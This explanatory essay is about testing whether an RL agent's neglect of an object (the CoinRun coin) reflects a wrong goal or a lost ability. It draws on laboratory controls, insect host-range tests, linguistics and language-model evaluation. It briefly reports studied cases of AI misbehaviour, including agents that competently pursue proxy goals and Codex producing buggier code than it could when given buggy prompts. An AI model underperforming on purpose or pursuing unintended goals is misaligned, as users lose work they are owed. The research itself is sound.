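# Testing whether an agent could have pursued an object before concluding that it did not want to

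## Why ignoring an object can mean two different things

In reinforcement learning, programmers train an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by giving it a numerical reward when it does what they intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

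An agent may run past a coin because it never learned to go for coins. Running right had always earned the reward, so it learned to run right and is indifferent to coins along the way. Alternatively, it may have learned to go for coins, but only when they look the way they did in training and are in the same places. It may then fail to recognise a coin halfway along a level, or be unable to reach the ledge where the coin sits. The run looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, experimenters have to test whether the agent could have collected the coin at all, preferably in a situation where nothing competes with the coin. They call this kind of test a positive control.

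### Wrong goals and lost abilities

Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. The intended goal is what the designers trained the agent to achieve, here collecting coins. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned the same reward in training but leads to different behavior in situations the agent did not train on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The goals "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" require different moves only when the cheese is somewhere else.

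"Wanting" here is shorthand for having a goal in the sense used in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), and it does not assume that a program has desires. The paper ascribes a goal to a model when an observer can view its behaviour as performing some task well, whether or not anything inside the model represents that goal.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that received correct feedback in training competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. A capability failure occurs when a system behaves poorly in a new situation because it can no longer do what the task needs. Shah and colleagues show both in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, it had a partner that visited them in the correct order, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got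 stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. It showed goal misgeneralization when they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skilfully avoided every obstacle as it followed this partner and repeatedly collected penalties, although it could observe them.

The misled agent scored far below zero, where an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues explain that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite for this distinction, called incapable failures benign and capable ones malign. Even a benign failure can be dangerous, such as when a drone cannot make out a power line.

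The two failures also need different repairs. An agent with the wrong goal needs training situations in which the two goals call for different actions and only the intended goal is rewarded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an adversary that keeps choosing the mazes where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible one. If the policy ignores the cheese, those are mazes with the cheese outside the corner. The repair for a lost ability depends on what the agent has lost. In slides on their CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives. Moving the coins around in training would do little to fix that.

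For the agent that runs past the coin, the same change in training could fix either problem. Scattering coins through the training levels breaks the link between coins and the right-hand end, and it also gives the agent practice at seeing and reaching coins in odd places. If the agent then improves, we still can't tell whether it hadn't wanted the coin or hadn't been able to pursue it.

Published definitions of goal misgeneralization leave room for this confusion. Langosco and colleagues introduce the term with an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and so goes to the wrong place, which sounds like a failure of recognition. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. If it is not, they call the problem a capability failure. Their condition seems more useful for choosing a repair,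 but it makes the diagnosis depend on the system's competence (what it is able to do), which its performance (what it does on a given occasion) may not reveal.

### Positive controls, negative controls and tests with one option

Laboratories have the same problem whenever a test comes back negative. miniPCR's *Teaching students about positive and negative controls in biology* gives the example of a negative virus test, which may mean that the patient is not infected or that the test is not working because the reagents have expired. So the technician also tests a sample known to contain the virus. If that sample comes back negative too, the test is not working. This is called a positive control, a condition in which the effect should appear if the test can detect it and the subject can produce it.

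A negative control guards against the opposite mistake. It contains everything except the ingredient of interest. JoVE's *Controls in Experiments* gives the example of a COVID test, where the negative control lacks the virus's genetic material, so a positive result points to contamination. The equivalent for a coin-collecting agent is an invisible coin. The agent will still bump into it now and then, and how often it does so is the chance baseline. Picking up coins in a positive control is evidence that the agent can pursue them only if it does so more often than that baseline.

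A single-option test is a positive control in which the neglected object is the only thing available to pursue. In a choice test, the object competes with another object, a place or a habit. Entomologists have long used both, because they need to know what else a foreign insect will attack before they release it against a pest or weed. *Assessing Host Ranges for Parasitoids and Predators Used for Classical Biological Control* (2004), a guide that Van Driesche, Murray and Reardon edited for the US Forest Service, describes a "no-choice" test, in which the insect is caged with one candidate species for a fixed period, and a choice test, in which it is offered two or more together.

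Refusal in the cage is still not enough to show that a wasp rejects a host. Some parasitic wasps emerge as adults with few or no mature eggs, so a young female may lay nothing even in a host she would otherwise accept. The guide therefore also requires experimenters to offer the usual host to other wasps from the same batch, or to the same wasps afterwards. It reserves the name "positive control" for this test. Its negative controls are caged hosts with no wasps, which show how many hosts would have died anyway.

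Tests for artificial agents also use this format. The first test battery of *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), a simulated arena modelled on animal experiments, opens with a category in which food is the only item present. The later battery in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) has preference tasks with forced and free choices, some in Y-shaped mazes.

An experimenter can easily remove a competing object, such as a second plant or a second piece of food, but a habit of running right is harder to remove. The experimenter could block the way with a wall just beyond the coin, but a coin beside a wall on the right is the arrangement the agent saw in training, so reaching it would not show whether the agent pursues coins elsewhere. A fairer test would put the coin to the left of the starting point and close off the right side.

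### Five things that can go wrong on the way to an object

Pursuing an object takes several abilities. Robots that search buildings for named objects, most of them simulated, show how each ability can fail. Their users specify the target, so when a search fails there is seldom any doubt about what the robot was trying to find. *GG-Nav* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 373 failed searches by one such system and found that the target had appeared in the robot's camera images in 254 of them.

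1. The agent has to detect the object. In the other 119 searches the target never came into view, and in 153 of the 254 it appeared only briefly, in frames that the model skipped. The simplest check is to run the same scene with the object in plain sight and again without it. Any consistent difference in behaviour proves detection. No difference leaves the matter open, since an agent that sees the object and has no use for it would also carry on as before.

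2. It has to recognise the object as the same kind of thing it met in training. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), wrong identification or placement of the target was the largest source of failure, with 115 of 600 searches, and in 72 of those the robot stopped at something it had mistaken for the target. Beds passed for sofas in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025), where misdetection accounted for 68 failures in 1,000 episodes. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ApexNav*, keep a separate category for robots that pass the target without recognising it. Such cases were rare and mostly involved small or ambiguous things such as plants and clothes. If the system outputs labels, the experimenter can read off the label it gives the object in its new place. If it has none, the object can go directly in front of it, in the new surroundings, with nothing else nearby.

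3. It has to know a route. Langosco and colleagues describe a policy for a small grid maze that has memorised one path from start to goal; move the start and it gets stuck. To check this, put something the agent reliably pursues at the spot where the neglected object lay. An agent that gets there has the route, and it also clears the two remaining steps.

4. It has to carry out the movements. *OpenFrontier* (2026) includes robots that detected the target and then got trapped while planning or executing the path to it. In the drone searches of *Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation* (2026), 21 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. Here the check is to mark out the path in advance and see whether the agent can follow it.

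5. It has to do all this in the time allowed. A further 27.5 per cent of the drone searches ran into the limit on the number of actions. Zhang and colleagues stopped each search after 500 steps, found that more robots ran out of steps in the data sets with larger buildings, and suggest a higher limit. Raising the limit and running the trial again is the check.

A single-option test requires all five steps at once. If the agent passes, all five work, at least in that place and layout. If it fails, the experimenter does not know which step failed, and the cause may be an auxiliary task demand, which is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. The test suite in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) includes control tasks for this reason. The suite measures object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist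 out of sight, and the paper tests its method on artificial "Achilles heel" agents that have this understanding but are weak in some other ability.

### Indifference and second place

An agent may also fail a single-option test because it is indifferent to the object, meaning that it can perceive and reach the object but has no tendency to pursue it. Indifference differs from ranking the object second, since an agent that ranks coins below the end of the level will take a coin when the end of the level is unavailable. A choice between the coin and the end of the level cannot distinguish indifference from a lower ranking, because the agent leaves the coin in both cases.

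Biologists have made this mistake. Before releasing a seed beetle in New Zealand and Australia to control broom, an invasive shrub, researchers tested it on a related plant, tagasaste, but only with broom present. The beetles ignored the tagasaste in the tests but attacked it after the release. Van Driesche and colleagues conclude that testing the beetles with tagasaste alone would presumably have revealed the risk, and they caution against mistaking a low-ranked host for a non-host.

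Even members of the same species can differ in how much of a preference they show when they have only one option. In *Novel hosts can incur fitness costs to a frugivorous insect pest*, female plum curculios (weevils that attack fruit) collected from blueberries laid 67 per cent of their eggs on blueberries when they also had peaches, but similar numbers on either fruit when given only one. Females collected from peaches laid 83 per cent of their eggs on peaches when they had both, and still laid significantly fewer on blueberries than on peaches when given only one fruit.

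Whether an animal pursues an object can also depend on when it is tested. Van Driesche and colleagues report an experiment with a parasitic wasp that prefers the pupae of the gypsy moth to those of another moth. About three days after emerging, females had a 30 per cent probability of accepting a gypsy moth pupa. They reached the same probability for the less-favoured moth only after about ten days without a host. Someone who tested them with that moth only on day three might well have concluded that they were indifferent to it.

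The delay before a female butterfly accepts a second plant can measure how strongly she prefers the first. *Field Studies Reveal Strong Postmating Isolation between Ecologically Divergent Butterfly Populations* describes a test that offered females two plants in alternation, without letting them lay eggs, and timed the gap between their first acceptance of each. The paper compares this to offering someone chocolate and carrots by turns and waiting until she is hungry enough to accept the carrot.

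Such methods rest on the hierarchy-threshold model, which *How the seed coat affects the mother's oviposition preference and larval performance* sets out for a bean beetle. In this model, plants are ranked by their acceptability to the insect, and she lays eggs on a plant when its acceptability exceeds a threshold that depends on her motivation. She may therefore lay on even the lowest-ranked plant, or on none of them if the highest-ranked falls below the threshold. The model is a simplification, since the beetles' ranking differed between tests with and without a choice, and in choice tests they never completely ignored any object, even glass beads.

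Preference scores for artificial agents can hide the threshold between objects an agent would pursue and objects it would ignore. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour, put them in mazes with two objects, and summarised their choices by giving each object a score. The probability of choosing A over B is then σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The scores predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs held back from the fitting. But the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five to every score would leave every probability unchanged. The lowest-scoring object may therefore be one the agent would fetch if it were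 alone in the maze or one it would never fetch. Brown and Young also record a third outcome, in which the agent reaches neither object within 200 steps, and model it separately later in the paper. An agent could reach neither object because it is indifferent to both or because it is lost in the maze.

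## Competence and performance in linguistics, animal psychology and AI

Fluent speakers stumble over words, lose track of how a sentence began and change their plans halfway through, so a recording of their speech is a poor guide to what they know of the language. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky therefore distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, the use of the language on actual occasions. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, unaffected by memory limits, distractions, errors and "shifts of attention and interest".

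### Sentences that people can build but not follow

The standard example of the difference between competence and performance is the centre-embedded sentence. English lets a speaker describe a noun by putting a clause straight after it, so "The nurse quit" can become "The nurse the doctor hired quit". Applying the same rule to "the doctor" gives "The nurse the doctor the patient sued hired quit". Most people cannot follow that on first hearing, although it breaks no rule. The listener has to remember three nouns and then match them to the verbs in reverse order: the patient sued, the doctor hired, the nurse quit. "The patient sued the doctor who hired the nurse who quit" reports the same events and is easy to follow, because the listener can deal with each clause before the next one starts.

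Some sentences are hard to follow because of the way their clauses nest. Chomsky calls them grammatical but unacceptable. Grammaticalness belongs to competence, while acceptability, which is how natural a sentence is and how easily people understand it without pencil and paper, belongs to performance. He argues that no rule of grammar could exclude these sentences. Even a limit on how often a speaker may reuse a rule would fail, because a sentence can become just as hard to follow when several different rules each apply once.

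In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) turned this into a model of a listener, a device that stores a complete grammar G but has a fixed amount of working memory, m. They score each sentence by how many times it nests a phrase inside another of the same type, with words on both sides. "The nurse quit" scores 0, the version with the doctor scores 1 and the version with the patient scores 2. For any grammar in a certain simple class, they can construct a device that interprets every sentence scoring m or less. A device with m = 1 can interpret the version with the doctor but not the one with the patient. Any sentence can be interpreted if m is large enough, and increasing m doesn't change the stored grammar. They acknowledge that English needs a richer kind of grammar, but they expect the conclusion to hold for richer kinds too.

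Miller and Chomsky then imagine a second device, designed to handle only the sentences that the first one manages. The two behave identically until they receive more memory. The first device then improves without further instruction because it already had the rule, while someone has to redesign the second. They compare the first device to a person who knows the rules of arithmetic but cannot do long sums in their head, and so needs only pencil and paper.

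In a positive control, the experimenter likewise changes the circumstances but not the system, and looks for the missing behaviour. Retraining the CoinRun agent on scattered coins changes the agent itself, so it does not test what the original agent could do.

### Children and the second horse

In the 1970s and early 1980s, psychologists tested whether young children understood relative clauses by asking them to act out sentences with toys, such as "the cow bumped the horse that jumped over the fence". Children under five did badly, and a typical mistake was to make the cow jump. In 1981 the linguist Susan Tavakolian proposed that their grammars did not yet allow them to attach a clause to a noun, so they treated the sentence as two statements joined by "and". Yet children of two and three already use relative clauses when they speak.

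In *Relative Acquisition* (1982), Henry Hamburger and Stephen Crain attributed children's errors with relative clauses to the choice of toys in the usual test. People say "the horse that jumped over the fence" to pick out one horse among several, but the test supplied only one horse, along with a cow and a third animal, so the clause was unnecessary. Children gave more correct answers when Hamburger and Crain put out at least two horses.

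They measured the improvement against children in somebody else's experiment, which weakened their evidence. Eisenberg (2002), in *Interpretation of relative clauses by young children*, instead tested the same sixteen three- and four-year-olds with different sets of toys: two of each animal in the sentence, one of each, or two of one and one of the other. The number of animals made no significant difference. She also pointed out that the changed test might make children look more knowledgeable than they are. If there are two horses and one cow, a child who knows only that relative clauses single out one of several things can choose the horse without working out the grammar.

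The children in her study acted out the second part of the sentence correctly just over half the time, close to what they would have achieved by guessing between two kinds of animal. They may have lacked the grammar, or something else about the task may still have made it too hard for them. In *Relative clause comprehension revisited*, Kidd (2003) disputed her conclusion on methodological grounds and argued that any account of how children acquire syntax has to allow for the effort of processing a sentence as they hear it.

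A year earlier, Kidd and Bavin (2002), in *English-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Relative Clauses*, had used a test designed by Letícia Correa that changes more than the number of toys. In her test, the relative clause refers to something the child has just seen. First one horse jumps over a sheep and another horse pushes a cow. Then the experimenter asks the child to make the pig bump the horse that jumped over the sheep. Kidd and Bavin had their 42 children, aged three to five, act out the opening scenes themselves to make sure they were paying attention. They also put the right and wrong horses at equal distances, so that a child who always grabbed the nearest toy would not pass by luck.

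Scores rose with age, but sentences with the clause in the middle were still significantly harder than sentences with the clause at the end. Limited working memory would produce that pattern, although Kidd and Bavin also point to how heavily English speakers rely on word order. The new test left this difficulty in place, so a researcher who had fixed only the problem with the toys would still have underestimated the children.

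### Explaining away every failure

The story also shows how a theorist could protect a claim of competence from any evidence by always finding something else to blame for a failure. The theorist could say the toys were wrong when children fail with one horse, and that the sentence was too long when they fail with two.

Chomsky leaves himself open to this objection. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will devise a test that settles whether a sentence is grammatical, and he holds that any proposed test must first agree with native speakers' intuitions in clear cases. A sceptic will call this circular, since any test that contradicted the intuitions would be rejected. Chomsky replies that linguists have masses of data about intuitions that nobody seriously questions, but lack a theory to explain them. That seems fair for adults whom a linguist can ask, but it does not help much with a three-year-old,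 or at all with a fish or a program that plays CoinRun.

A more general reply is that anyone who blames an obstacle for a failure has to name it, remove it and show that the ability then appears. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) in effect set two conditions for calling something an auxiliary task demand. It must make performance worse, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Sentence length would fail the second condition in a test of whether someone can remember long sentences.

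Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, add that a failure is good evidence of inability only when no equally good explanation leaves the ability intact. Taken alone, that rule makes it fairly easy to excuse failures. It becomes stricter if a good explanation has to predict where the subject will succeed. "The children were confused" is too vague to meet that requirement. "The children needed a second horse" meets it by predicting fewer errors when there are two horses, which Eisenberg could test.

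A specific explanation of why people fail at a task despite having the competence for it can be wrong. Chomsky noticed that nesting a clause inside another of the same type seems to make a sentence harder to understand than other nesting does, which a simple shortage of memory would not explain. He suggested that listeners have one procedure for each type of phrase and cannot restart a procedure before it finishes. When psychologists later tested this idea, listeners seemed to treat multiply embedded sentences as ungrammatical attempts at singly embedded ones, which counts against it. This weakened the support for the wider claim that people know the rule but did not refute that claim.

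### How hungry does a fish have to be?

Animal psychologists cannot ask their subjects for intuitions, and they must also account for motivation. If rats learn a task and goldfish do not, the fish may be unable to learn it, or they may not be hungry enough to work for the food. Experimenters cannot be sure of making both species equally hungry, because nobody knows how many days without food make a goldfish as hungry as a rat is after one day.

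In *Toward a Comparative Psychology of Learning* (1960), M. E. Bitterman proposed "control by systematic variation" in place of trying to equate conditions such as hunger across species. If hunger explains why fish fail a task, there must be some level of hunger at which they would succeed, so the experimenter trains groups of fish at many levels, from well fed to very hungry. If no group learns, hunger alone does not explain the failure, and the experimenter varies something else, such as the size of the reward or how well the fish can see the signals. Goldfish at first seemed unable to improve, as rats do, on a task in which the rewarded choice keeps switching, but under different training conditions they improved too.

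Euan Macphail, in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), argued that the search for other explanations of an animal's failure has no natural end. An experimenter who has ruled out hunger, reward and vision can still suspect the gap between trials, the water temperature or the movement the fish has to make. These variables may also matter only in combination. Testing every combination of five variables at four levels each takes 4⁵, or 1,024, groups of fish, and a sixth variable raises that to 4,096. Macphail concluded that existing experiments had not ruled out explanations of this kind, and he defended the hypothesis that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. Critics objected that on his terms no failure could count as evidence that a species is less intelligent. A similar complaint is made about competence in linguistics.

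Macphail seems right that no finite set of failures proves inability, but people rarely need proof. If fish fail under every condition that anyone has reason to think matters, it is reasonable to conclude provisionally that they cannot do the task. His challenge also applies only to claims of inability, because one group of fish learning the task in a properly controlled experiment is enough to show that fish can learn it.

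These tests are easier to run on artificial agents than on animals. Experimenters can copy a trained program and start every run from the same state, so it is never tired or full from the previous run. In a simple simulated maze, testing 1,024 combinations of lighting, distance and wall layout may take an afternoon. But the experimenter still has to think of the right variable to test, and the list of possible variables is open-ended.

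### Fair tests for language models

The psychologist Chaz Firestone brought these ideas to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), which focuses on systems that classify images. He called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which neither people nor machines fail because of constraints unrelated to the ability being tested. A person shown a picture of static can say that it looks like static, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels has to choose one of them, such as "armadillo". Firestone suggests giving people the same restricted choice, or giving machines human limits such as poor peripheral vision. If the same task cannot be fair to both, he would give each a version that suits it.

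Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models. To avoid assuming that a program "knows" things, they define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student might pass a test by cheating or fail it because of nerves. Psychologists who study people look out for both problems, but those who study language models look almost exclusively for success without competence. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to credit programs with human abilities on weak evidence. They think this caution has produced a bias towards assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability.

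*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, 2024) compares two ways of testing a model's grammar. One is to show the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English. The other is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar takes more than sensitivity to grammar. The gap was widest in smaller models, so a researcher who only asked the question could have exaggerated how much grammar a model gains as it grows.

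The same thing happened with nested sentences like the one about the nurse. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across embedded clauses. Andrew Lampinen replied in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. The examples didn't change the models' weights, so by Miller and Chomsky's criterion the models already had the ability.

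Hu and Frank's models are now several generations old, and newer ones have revealed other obstacles. In a later version of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf add one such obstacle, a limit on how much computation a model may do before it answers. In one example, a craftsman needs larger jars, and a model has to decide whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. It prefers "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and "glow sticks" after more. A tester who allowed only the short run would have blamed the model for an error caused by the limit.

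Interference inside a network can also hide an ability. Researchers trained a small network to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. The network formed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering with its results on new sums until later training removed them. A habit of running right could similarly mask an agent's ability to go for coins. To detect that ability, an experimenter would have to look inside the agent or find a situation that does not trigger the habit.

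Some obstacles come from the form of the input. Language models receive text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, and in 2024 they were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues liken this to a problem of perception, because a model that receives the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry" has no direct access to the letters.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in both directions within one experiment. The experiment used 480 puzzles, each showing a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 for the finished grid and the rule they had followed, then judged whether the rule captured the idea behind the puzzle.

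OpenAI's o3 got 76 per cent right when it received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, and could run computer code. People, who saw pictures, got 73 per cent right. But for about 27 per cent of its correct grids, o3 gave a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 per cent for people. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed removing the two smallest objects, using the colours' code numbers to break ties. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Similarly, always running right works on every training level of CoinRun but misses a coin placed in the middle of a level.

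When the grids were presented as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, but the models' rules suffered less. Using computer code, o3 produced the right grid in 29 per cent of puzzles and an intended rule in 40 per cent. The figures were 6 and 24 per cent for Gemini, and 7 and 14 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' abilities with text and understated them with pictures. The method assumes that the rule a model states is the one it used. This cannot be guaranteed, although the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases that the researchers checked. People's rules were also harder to compare, because about a fifth of those given with correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify.

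### When lack of interest is the finding

Most of this work guards against concluding too soon that a child, an animal or a program lacks an ability. Someone who says that an agent ran past a coin because it did not want the coin can make the opposite mistake of assuming that the agent could have collected it.

Bitterman varies how hungry the fish are so that he can attribute any remaining failure to ability. Chomsky likewise lists shifts of interest among the things that obscure what a speaker knows, and Millière and Rathkopf mention animals that may fail a mirror test of self-recognition only because they have no motive to remove the mark the experimenter put on them. In these cases, lack of motivation can hide an ability. When an agent passes a coin, lack of motivation is the explanation being tested, so the researcher has to vary the demands on ability before a remaining failure can count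 as evidence about the agent's goal.

Giving a subject the benefit of the doubt can do more harm in AI research than in animal psychology. A psychologist who wrongly assumes that a goldfish could learn a task may, at worst, waste some experiments. But if a researcher wrongly assumes that an agent could have collected a coin, the result is a false report that the agent has the wrong goal, and its designers may then attempt the wrong repair.

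In the picture puzzles, Beger and colleagues found that the models had trouble reading the size of the grid from the picture. When they let o3 run code, which it could use to analyse the image, its score rose from 6 per cent to 29. An observer who saw o3 state the right rule and then hand in the wrong grid could easily mistake this difficulty for a lack of effort, if they took the rule as proof that o3 could solve the puzzle.

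## What a passed or failed control shows

A claim that an agent has the wrong goal depends on how "wrong goal" is defined. Published definitions differ in how much evidence of the agent's ability they require, and one requires none.

### Three definitions of a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues set two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and it must behave as if it were pursuing some goal. To make the second condition precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, written τ. It may come from an "agent" that is trying to maximise some reward function R, or from a "device" d, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. Nobody knows in advance which reward function or which rule is at work, so each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand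 (η):

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

These averages are the agent mixture and the device mixture. A policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. The candidate goals were the squares, and the candidate devices were rules that reacted only to the kind of square directly ahead. The calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a simulated walker that always went straight to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for the policy that had memorised a single path.

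Those verdicts seem right, but the first walker was a script that took the shortest route to the old square, wherever the goal now was. A program that could do nothing else would still meet the definition. So would a CoinRun agent that ran to the right competently but could not see coins in the middle of a level. The definition therefore doesn't require a positive control. It is also hard to apply outside small grids, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge.

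Shah and colleagues rule out the blind agent by requiring that the model be capable of the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally call a model capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training a new model from scratch. A researcher who follows them needs some evidence of ability, and a positive control is one way to get it.

The paper's checklist for choosing examples is looser, though. It requires only clear capabilities that the model visibly keeps in the new situation. For the agent that followed its partner round the coloured spheres, the paper lists moving around the environment and imitating another agent. An agent could do both and still be unable to work out the right order of the spheres by itself.

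In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a paper about the program-writing language model Codex, Chen and colleagues (2021) give sufficient conditions for calling a model misaligned with the user's intent. The model must produce B when the user would prefer A, while being capable both of producing A and of telling situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. They also give sufficient conditions for saying that a model is capable of A. Either prompting, brief retraining or surgery on the network brings the ability out, or the model can do some other task that is impossible without A. They acknowledge in a footnote that the definition has various problems.

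CoinRun would need two positive controls. One would show that the agent can collect a coin from the middle of a level. The other would show that it can tell a level with the coin in the middle from a level with the coin at the end. Without that second ability, the agent could not detect when it needs to do something other than run to the right.

Chen and colleagues also ask whether a model must have an ability in the same situation where it fails to show it. Codex wrote buggier code after a prompt containing subtle bugs than after a prompt containing good code, and they took the better code as proof that it could have avoided the bugs. But the buggy prompt might have made the model unable to write good code in that situation. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since its training data was full of similar bugs.

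The same doubt applies to a single-option test, because it removes the competing object. Some brain-damaged patients can detect an object only when nothing else is beside it. So even if an agent fetches a lone coin, it may not have been able to fetch the one it ran past.

### How far one test should move an opinion

Suppose an agent passes a coin on its way to something else, and three explanations seem equally likely: it can get the coin but wants it less than the other thing, it can get the coin but is indifferent to it, or it can't get the coin. The agent would leave the coin in all three cases, so the choice test can't distinguish between them.

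Now put the coin in a maze by itself. Assume that an agent that merely ranks coins lower will reach it 90 per cent of the time, while an indifferent agent or an unable one will bump into it 10 per cent of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the new probabilities. Multiply the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of the observed result under that explanation, then rescale so that the three add up to 1. If the agent reaches the coin, the probability that it ranks coins lower is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.82. (The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel.)

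| | Able, ranks the coin lower | Able, indifferent | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Agent reaches the lone coin | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Agent does not reach it | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Agent reaches it, but accidental contact has a chance of 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

After a pass, the probability that the agent can get the coin rises from 0.67 to 0.91, and the probability that it is indifferent to coins falls from 0.33 to 0.09. A pass is therefore evidence against the claim that the agent does not want coins. It supports the weaker claim that the agent wants something else more.

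After a failed control, indifference and inability are equally likely, at 0.47 each. The tie doesn't depend on the particular numbers. As long as an indifferent agent and an unable one bump into the coin equally often, they will produce the same results however many times the experimenter repeats the test. A failure does make it unlikely that the agent ranks coins just below something else, but it doesn't prove either inability or indifference.

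The starting probabilities are a matter of judgement. Someone who first gave the lower ranking a 10 per cent chance, and the other two explanations 45 per cent each, would give the lower ranking 50 per cent after a pass. Whatever the starting probabilities, a pass multiplies the odds of the lower ranking against either other explanation by nine.

That factor depends on accidental contact being rare. In a cramped maze, an agent that ignores the coin might touch it 55 per cent of the time, and a pass then leaves the probability of the lower ranking at only 0.45. The experimenter therefore needs a chance baseline, measured in the same mazes as the test and with the competing object removed. Removing the object matters because an agent without its usual target may wander and bump into more things.

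Repeated trials can make up for a high rate of accidental contact. If the agent reaches the coin in nine trials out of ten, the probabilities become about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, even when that rate is 55 per cent. But the ten trials need different layouts, because a program that always takes the same action in the same state would otherwise do the same thing ten times, which amounts to a single trial.

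A pass can be uninformative if the coin lies where the agent would have gone anyway. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in its usual corner. They use the term to analyse training, but it also applies to controls. A mouse that always heads for that corner will reach the cheese whether or not it can see it, so a pass leaves the probability of each of the three explanations at one third.

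### Uninformative failures in drug trials

A medical trial's failure to find an effect is uninformative if the trial lacks assay sensitivity. ICH E10, international guidance on control groups published by the FDA, the American drug regulator, defines this as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have shown that it does.

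The guidance recommends a trial in which one group of patients receives the new drug, another a placebo, and a third a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial was sensitive enough and the new drug is probably ineffective. If neither beats the placebo, the trial does not show whether the new drug works. A trial that finds a difference between two treatments does not need the known drug as a check, because it has already shown that it can detect a difference.

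A known drug's past record can't always replace testing it again. Many well-controlled trials have found that standard drugs for depression, anxiety and angina work, but in other well-controlled trials they fail to beat a placebo. One reason is that many patients in the placebo groups improve without the drug. This resembles the cramped maze, where the agent touches the coin so often by accident that deliberate pursuit is hard to detect.

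For the coin, the three groups would be trials with an ordinary coin, an invisible coin as the placebo, and an object the agent is known to fetch, all in the same places. If the agent gets the familiar object but reaches the ordinary coin no more often than the invisible one, the coin has no detectable effect on where the agent goes. A drug regulator can stop at "no effect" because an ineffective drug is useless whatever the reason, but someone repairing the agent needs to know why the coin has no effect. Fetching the familiar object shows that the agent can cross the maze, but not that it can recognise a coin.

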